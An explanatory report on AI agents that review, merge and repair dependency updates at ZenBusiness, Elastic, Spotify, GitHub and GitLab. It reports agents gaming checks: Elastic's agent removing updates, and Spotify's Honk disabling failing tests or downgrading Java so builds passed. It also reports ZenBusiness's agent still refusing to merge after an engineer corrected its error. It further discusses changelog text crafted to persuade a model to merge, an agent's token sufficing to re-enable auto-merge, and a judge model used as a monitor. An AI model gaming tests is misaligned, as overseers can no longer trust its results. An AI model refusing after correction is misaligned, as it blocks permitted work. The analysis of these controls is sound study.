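In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency, running each task three times. Among runs where the agent chose to use the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. The results depended heavily on how the agent added the package. Neither model chose an outdated version in the npm or Python tasks, mostly because they used installation commands that look up the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both models wrote an old version from memory in all 30 runs. For example, they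 requested version 4 of one common component that was at version 7.

The study had no human comparison, and people copy old version numbers too. Its strict definition of "outdated" also covers everything except the latest release, so an agent that deliberately waited three days before using a new release would count as having made a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks outdated versions and tells the agent which version to use instead. It corrected 93% of the cases for Opus and 96% for DeepSeek. However, a rule that always requires the newest release conflicts with a cooldown and would have pushed agents towards the malicious version of axios while it was available.

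*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people, using 117,062 dependency changes from real pull requests. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Overall, agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

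The second comparison means little because the two groups may have been doing different work, with many of the people setting out to fix vulnerabilities. The repairs that the vulnerable choices would need are more informative. A safe version already existed for more than 80% of these choices in both groups, but reaching it required a new major version for 36.8% of the agents' choices and only 12.9% of people's. This suggests that the agents' versions were often much older.

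Such choices affect relatively few pull requests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that agents added a new dependency in 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, and specified a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added. If a project also runs Dependabot, it will usually receive a proposal to update an old version soon afterwards, but the agent may already have written code that depends on the old version.

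### What an agent can do that an update bot can't

When a new release requires changes to a project's code, an update bot can only report the problem. One DepBench task involves glob, a JavaScript package that finds files by name. Version 10 replaced the function `glob.sync` with `globSync`, so every use of the old name had to change. A developer made the changes by hand after Dependabot proposed the upgrade. The best agent in the benchmark completed about half of the upgrades that needed repairs of this kind or harder ones, a substantial improvement over leaving a failing pull request that nobody has time to fix.

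An agent can also read the release notes and act on them, though it often doesn't. The best combination in DepBench consulted documentation in only 18 of its 203 runs. Reading more didn't guarantee success, since Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code consulted documentation in 120 runs and solved only 57 tasks. Luo and colleagues then wrote short instructions for agents to consult the migration guide, search the whole project for affected code and rerun the checks after the last edit. With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99. Luo and colleagues based the instructions on agents' failures on the same tasks, so the improvement on other tasks could be smaller.

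Missing tests may be the most useful thing an agent can add, because they also improve the evidence for later updates by bots. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request in which Claude Code raised the share of a project's code covered by its tests from 70% to 94%. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that included test changes grew from 31% to 52% during 2025. In the earlier example of 300 updates, better tests reduced broken merges in direct proportion.

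The new tests help only if they check for the right result. If the agent that misread the gift page's dates also writes the test, it may enter 03/04 and expect a delivery in March. The test will then pass, and will fail if someone later corrects the code.

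## How are language models used in dependency updating now?

Language models now assess pull requests opened by dependency-update bots, repair code broken by the bots' updates, and carry out whole upgrades themselves. The more code a model can change, the less power companies tend to give it to merge. ZenBusiness, an American company that helps people set up small businesses, lets a model merge updates overnight, but that model can't edit any files. When models repair or rewrite code, a person usually decides whether to merge the result.

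### A model that judges Dependabot's pull requests

Before ZenBusiness built its system, the Dependabot Janitor, it standardised its Dependabot settings, according to the company's *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch*. Until then, each repository had its own schedules, titles and groups. One might put major security updates in the same pull request as patches for development tools. Software can't easily sort pull requests that follow no common pattern, so the platform team wrote one configuration for each kind of package, with grouped patch updates, separate major updates, predictable titles and a cooldown. Repository owners can opt in to these configurations.

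The Janitor then works through these steps every night:

1. An ordinary program finds all the open Dependabot pull requests in the company's repositories. It drops those that teams have excluded, those with merge conflicts and those above the highest type of update that the repository accepts.
2. The program sends the rest to an agent running Claude, in one batch per repository.
3. The agent reads a copy of the repository and its CI set-up, and judges whether the tests would catch a fault in the code that the update affects.
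4. It checks whether each pull request can merge. If the build is red, it reads the logs to work out whether the update caused the failure.
5. For a major update, it reads the changelog, looks for affected code and recommends merging or waiting.
6. It merges patch and minor updates that have passed every step. It adds a label and an explanation to the others and leaves them for a person.

The program skips labelled pull requests on later nights, so the agent doesn't keep diagnosing the same failure. A developer who has fixed the problem removes the label to put the pull request back in the queue.

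The third step is the main difference from a rule-based gate, which treats every green build the same. The agent in effect estimates d, the chance that the build catches a break, for the code an update touches. One ZenBusiness service had hundreds of passing tests that ran on every pull request, but none covered the modules affected by the update, which were those that used the database. A reviewer would have seen the usual green checks and a two-line change.

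The agent can also overlook evidence. It held back updates to the company's WordPress site because the only check it found was a security scanner. It had missed an outside service that put each pull request on a preview website, where people clicked around to look for faults. When an engineer pointed this out, the agent acknowledged the mistake but still refused to merge, because the preview showed that the site could be deployed but produced no report on whether it worked correctly.

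### Why the Janitor never merges major versions

ZenBusiness considers major updates the most likely to look harmless and then cause an incident. The agent may recommend or approve a major update, but only the team may merge it.

ZenBusiness bars its AI agent from merging major dependency updates and enforces this rule in three places. An ordinary program can remove major updates before the agent sees them, the agent's instructions forbid merging them, and separate instructions for the merging step repeat the ban. ZenBusiness considers the program the strongest protection because the model can't misjudge updates that have already been removed.

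But some teams want the agent to investigate major updates, so the program lets those through. The ban on merging them then depends on the model following written instructions. The agent also reads the changelog, where the publisher of a malicious release could include text meant to persuade the model to merge. It would be safer if the merging tool itself rejected major updates.

Other limits hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. The agent's tools let it approve, merge, label and comment, but not push code, and it never receives the access token they use. If the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it, the agent might merge a bad update, but it couldn't write one or weaken a test so that the update passes.

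### What ZenBusiness reports

The Janitor started running in mid-June 2026. Seven weeks later, it covered about thirty repositories, had merged about 250 updates, and had returned more than 800 to people, who had dealt with about 245 of them. ZenBusiness defends this low merge rate by arguing that people would have had to handle the returned updates anyway and now receive an explanation with each one. Some teams have also improved their tests so that the Janitor will merge more updates.

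The company doesn't report how many of the 250 merges caused problems, and acknowledges that it has no evaluation of the agent's judgement. It argues that it can manage without one for now because the agent holds back any update it is unsure about, and a mistaken refusal only leads to a manual review. That is a reasonable argument about refusals, but it doesn't show that the merges were safe. Even if all 250 had gone well, the true failure rate could still be about 1.2%.

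A small experiment suggests that a model can easily miss a risky update if it doesn't examine the code. In *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, Fan, Yin and Chen (2026) asked a DeepSeek model which of 60 dependency pull requests were likely to need repairs. Twelve needed them, and the model identified five of those. It had no access to the repositories and couldn't run CI, so its task was harder than the Janitor's nightly work.

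### Models that repair a broken update

Since April 2026, GitHub has let users assign a Dependabot alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent reads the security advisory, looks at how the project uses the vulnerable package, and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix. It also tries to fix any test failures the update causes. Users can assign several agents to the same alert and compare their drafts, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026).

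GitHub won't merge a draft pull request until someone marks it as ready, and it tells users to always review the agent's work. The feature requires paid plans and starts from a security alert, so it doesn't cover routine version updates that break the build.

A GitLab feature still in beta acts with less human involvement. When the pipeline fails on a dependency update that another GitLab agent proposed, a model reads the error logs and release notes, commits a fix to the same branch and runs the pipeline again. GitLab's *Agentic Breaking Change Resolution Flow* advises users to review the result before merging. That advice doesn't block a merge, so a project that automatically merges passing builds would also need a rule requiring a person's approval.

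Mend's Merge Confidence workflows can merge highly rated updates, as *The Mend Renovate family of dependency update tools* describes, but they can't repair broken ones. Renovate users can add their own repair agent, as one team at Elastic, a search software company, has done.

### How Elastic repairs Renovate's pull requests

Elastic's *CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI* describes an extra CI step that starts Claude Code after a failed build. The team maintains a large repository with about 500 regularly updated dependencies. Renovate merges updates automatically if the integration tests pass, so most of the developers' work on updates came from the ones that failed.

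Before the agent starts, a script adds a label that stops Renovate from changing the branch. Otherwise Renovate would rebuild the branch whenever the main branch changed, which would cancel the agent's test runs. The script also turns off auto-merge for that pull request, and stops if it can't. The agent then reads the logs, edits the code and reruns the parts of the build that failed. If they pass, it pushes its changes, and the full pipeline starts again. A person must review and merge the result.

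Turning off auto-merge is a simple way to ensure that a version update merges automatically only if it passes without the agent's help. But the agent has the same GitHub token that the script uses to turn off auto-merge, so it could in principle turn auto-merge back on. Elastic gives no sign that this has happened. A repository rule requiring human approval would be harder for an agent to undo.

The agent sometimes took another shortcut: it made a failed build pass by removing the update, which left the project on the old version. Elastic now instructs it never to lower a version and to report failure instead. GitHub, however, describes downgrading as useful when a release contains malware and no fixed version exists. A general ban on downgrades would therefore block some legitimate repairs, and a gate can't distinguish these from the shortcut by the version number alone.

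Elastic's agent repaired 24 pull requests in its first month, when it covered 45% of the dependencies. Elastic estimates that this saved 20 days of development work, but doesn't report how many repairs failed or how many of the successful ones developers later had to correct. The script labels both successful and failed attempts, so the team could calculate a success rate.

Individual developers use similar arrangements. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes agents that start work five times a day on a small computer. They fix red builds, bring Dependabot's branches up to date and write new features, but he reviews and merges every pull request himself.

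### Which updates need an agent?

Most updates need no code changes, so running an agent on all of them would waste money and CI time. Fan and colleagues tried to predict which updates would need repairs from each pull request's title and a few facts about it, such as whether a bot wrote it. They collected 497 pull requests by searching for terms that suggested trouble, such as "fix" and "rollback", but only 72 of them had needed substantial repairs.

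An agent given the 99 pull requests with the highest predicted risk would have received 37 of the 72 updates that needed work, compared with about 14 if the 99 had been chosen at random. The prediction is clearly useful, but it missed almost half of those updates.

Elastic and GitLab send an update to the agent only after a build fails, so they don't need to predict which updates will need repair. This is simpler and probably better for ordinary repairs, but the agent never receives an update that changes the software's behaviour while the tests still pass.

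### Why Spotify replaced scripts with an agent

Spotify's Fleet Management system originally used fixed scripts to change code in thousands of software components. The scripts worked well for updating version numbers, but the task became much harder when an upgrade also changed how code had to use a library. If a library renames a function, for example, a script needs instructions for components that call it directly, components that call it through a helper, and tests that replace it with a mock.

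Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that the company's script for updating Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines for this reason, and that few teams had the expertise to write such scripts. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that scripts could move 70% of the components in a typical migration in under a week, but the remaining 30% were much harder. Platform teams often stopped at that point, leaving both the old and new approaches in use, which made the next migration more complicated.

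In early 2025 Spotify began replacing the scripts with an agent, which it now calls Honk. An engineer describes the change in ordinary language, and Honk edits each component separately. The existing system still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests, collects reviews and merges the changes.

Researchers have also used agents to write the scripts. In *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026), models wrote small programs to repair Java code after breaking updates. With the best-performing tool, 66 of the 84 valid programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro led to a successful build, compared with 38 of 141 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2 of 85 for Qwen3-30B. These success rates leave out invalid programs, and a successful build doesn't prove that the repair was correct. A reviewer can check a program like this once before a team applies it to many components.

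### How Honk tests its changes

Honk can call a single tool to check its work. The tool detects which build system the project uses, so the agent doesn't have to. The tool then runs the formatting checks, build and tests, and returns a short summary of any errors.

At first these checks ran on the same machines as the agent. Those machines lacked some of the necessary passwords and couldn't build iPhone apps, which require Apple's operating system, so Spotify moved the checks to its normal CI system. Honk now pushes a branch, waits while a separate service runs the builds, and corrects any errors. It opens a pull request only after the branch passes.

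Honk's changes therefore run in the same conditions as everyone else's, and reviewers don't receive pull requests with failing builds. But CI runs whatever tests are on the branch, so if the agent has deleted a test, it won't run even when the build moves to another machine.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways in which the agent can fail:

| Failure | Effect |
|---|---|
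| Honk produces no pull request | a minor annoyance, since someone may have to make the change by hand |
| The pull request fails CI | an engineer has to decide whether to finish half-working code |
| The pull request passes CI but is wrong | faulty code may reach production, and reviewers can easily miss it |

Spotify considers the last failure the most serious. The causes it gives are weak test coverage and agents that make unrequested changes or can't work out how to run the tests.

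### The second model, and why Spotify removed it

Early versions of Honk sometimes made a build pass by disabling failing tests or moving a project to an older version of Java. To catch this, Spotify added a second model, called a judge, to check whether the proposed change matched the engineer's request. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of the changes, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected the problem after about half of the rejections.

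Spotify had removed the judge by March 2026. InfoQ reports that its engineers said the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. They found that, as the main model improved, telling it to check its own work was enough.

That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures, because Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge's accuracy when it reported the rejection rate in December 2025. If nearly all the rejections were correct, the judge was preventing a lot of bad pull requests, but if half were mistaken, it was also wasting a lot of good work. Spotify could find out by running the judge on recent changes without letting it block them and having engineers review a sample of its rejections.

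The judge also missed faults in changes that appeared to do what was asked. ZenML's *Autonomous Codebase Migration at Scale Using LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), a summary of a talk by Spotify engineers, describes an upgrade to a new version of a client, the code that one service uses to contact another. The program should have created the client once, at startup. The agent's code created a new one for every request, each with its own network connections, which could have overwhelmed the other service with enough traffic. The build passed and the judge accepted the change. The speakers used the case to explain why they still needed human reviewers.

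### Who merges Honk's changes?

People still approve most of Honk's changes. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls human review the final check and says Spotify is still working out which changes could safely merge without it, with documentation as one candidate.

Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them without human review, according to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Niklas Gustavsson, the company's chief architect, described this work as "all pre-AI" in the talk transcribed in Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, so the figure doesn't measure the reliability of Honk, Spotify's coding agent. He also said that Spotify was already approving some pull requests automatically, but didn't say whether Honk had written any of them.

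The number of changes is straining human review. Honk took three months to get its first 1,000 pull requests merged, but by March 2026 it had 1,000 merged every ten days. Spotify's developers now have 76% more pull requests to review than before, counting those they write with other AI tools.

One of Spotify's responses is to let the engineer who runs a migration approve its pull requests. This engineer knows what the migration should do and may have seen the same mistake in other repositories. But they know less about each service than its team does, and they wrote the instructions the agent followed. If those instructions contain a mistake, the engineer could approve it many times.

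### A migration without tests

A later post in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes how a team used Honk to replace two widely used datasets, which fed about 1,800 data pipelines directly. The pipelines used three frameworks, and the team gave up on using Honk for one of them, Scio, because the code varied too much for a single set of instructions.

For the other two, the team first had Claude adapt a migration guide written for engineers. The guide left gaps, and Honk often matched old data fields to the wrong new ones. Its results improved once the team supplied complete tables of matching fields. Where the right choice depended on how a pipeline used the data, the team told Honk to leave the code unchanged and add a comment for the owners.

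These pipelines rarely had tests that ran during a build, so Honk couldn't check its work. The owners had to test all the changes by hand before merging them. The team eventually rolled out 240 pull requests.

The post estimates that Honk saved ten weeks of engineering work. The real saving was probably smaller, because the post gives the same estimate for migrating all the pipelines by hand, including the Scio pipelines that Honk didn't migrate. The post also doesn't say whether the estimate allows for the time that the owners spent testing.

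### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the published results come from companies describing their own systems:

| System | Who can merge? | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| ZenBusiness's Janitor | the agent, for patch and minor updates | about 250 merged and more than 800 returned in seven weeks |
| GitHub's agents | a person, after reviewing a draft | none in the announcement |
| GitLab's repair feature | depends on the project's rules | none in the documentation |
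| Elastic's repair agent | a person | 24 pull requests repaired in a month |
| Spotify's Honk | usually a person | about 1,000 pull requests merged every ten days |

Some of these companies also have products to sell. Spotify offers Honk to other businesses, and Anthropic supplies the model behind it. Spotify reports saving 60–90% of the time on migrations, while the title of Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* gives only the top of that range. Neither figure comes with a count of faults found after merging. Spotify also hasn't said whether Honk wrote the upgrade that failed in production in 2026.

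None of these companies has published a controlled comparison of its system with a rule-based gate. GOV.UK's much simpler service merged almost 200 updates without incident, so the Janitor's 250 merges don't show that a model's judgement makes merging safer. If one system's merges failed 1% of the time and the other's 2%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 updates from each system to detect the difference reliably.

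A faster test of the Janitor would use the method that Hejderup and Gousios applied to Java projects. Researchers could plant small faults in the dependencies of repositories whose tests the Janitor had approved and of repositories whose tests it had rejected, then run the tests. If the approved tests caught far more of the faults, the model's judgement would add information that a passing build doesn't provide. If both sets caught about the same share, ZenBusiness could replace the model's judgement with a simpler rule without losing anything.
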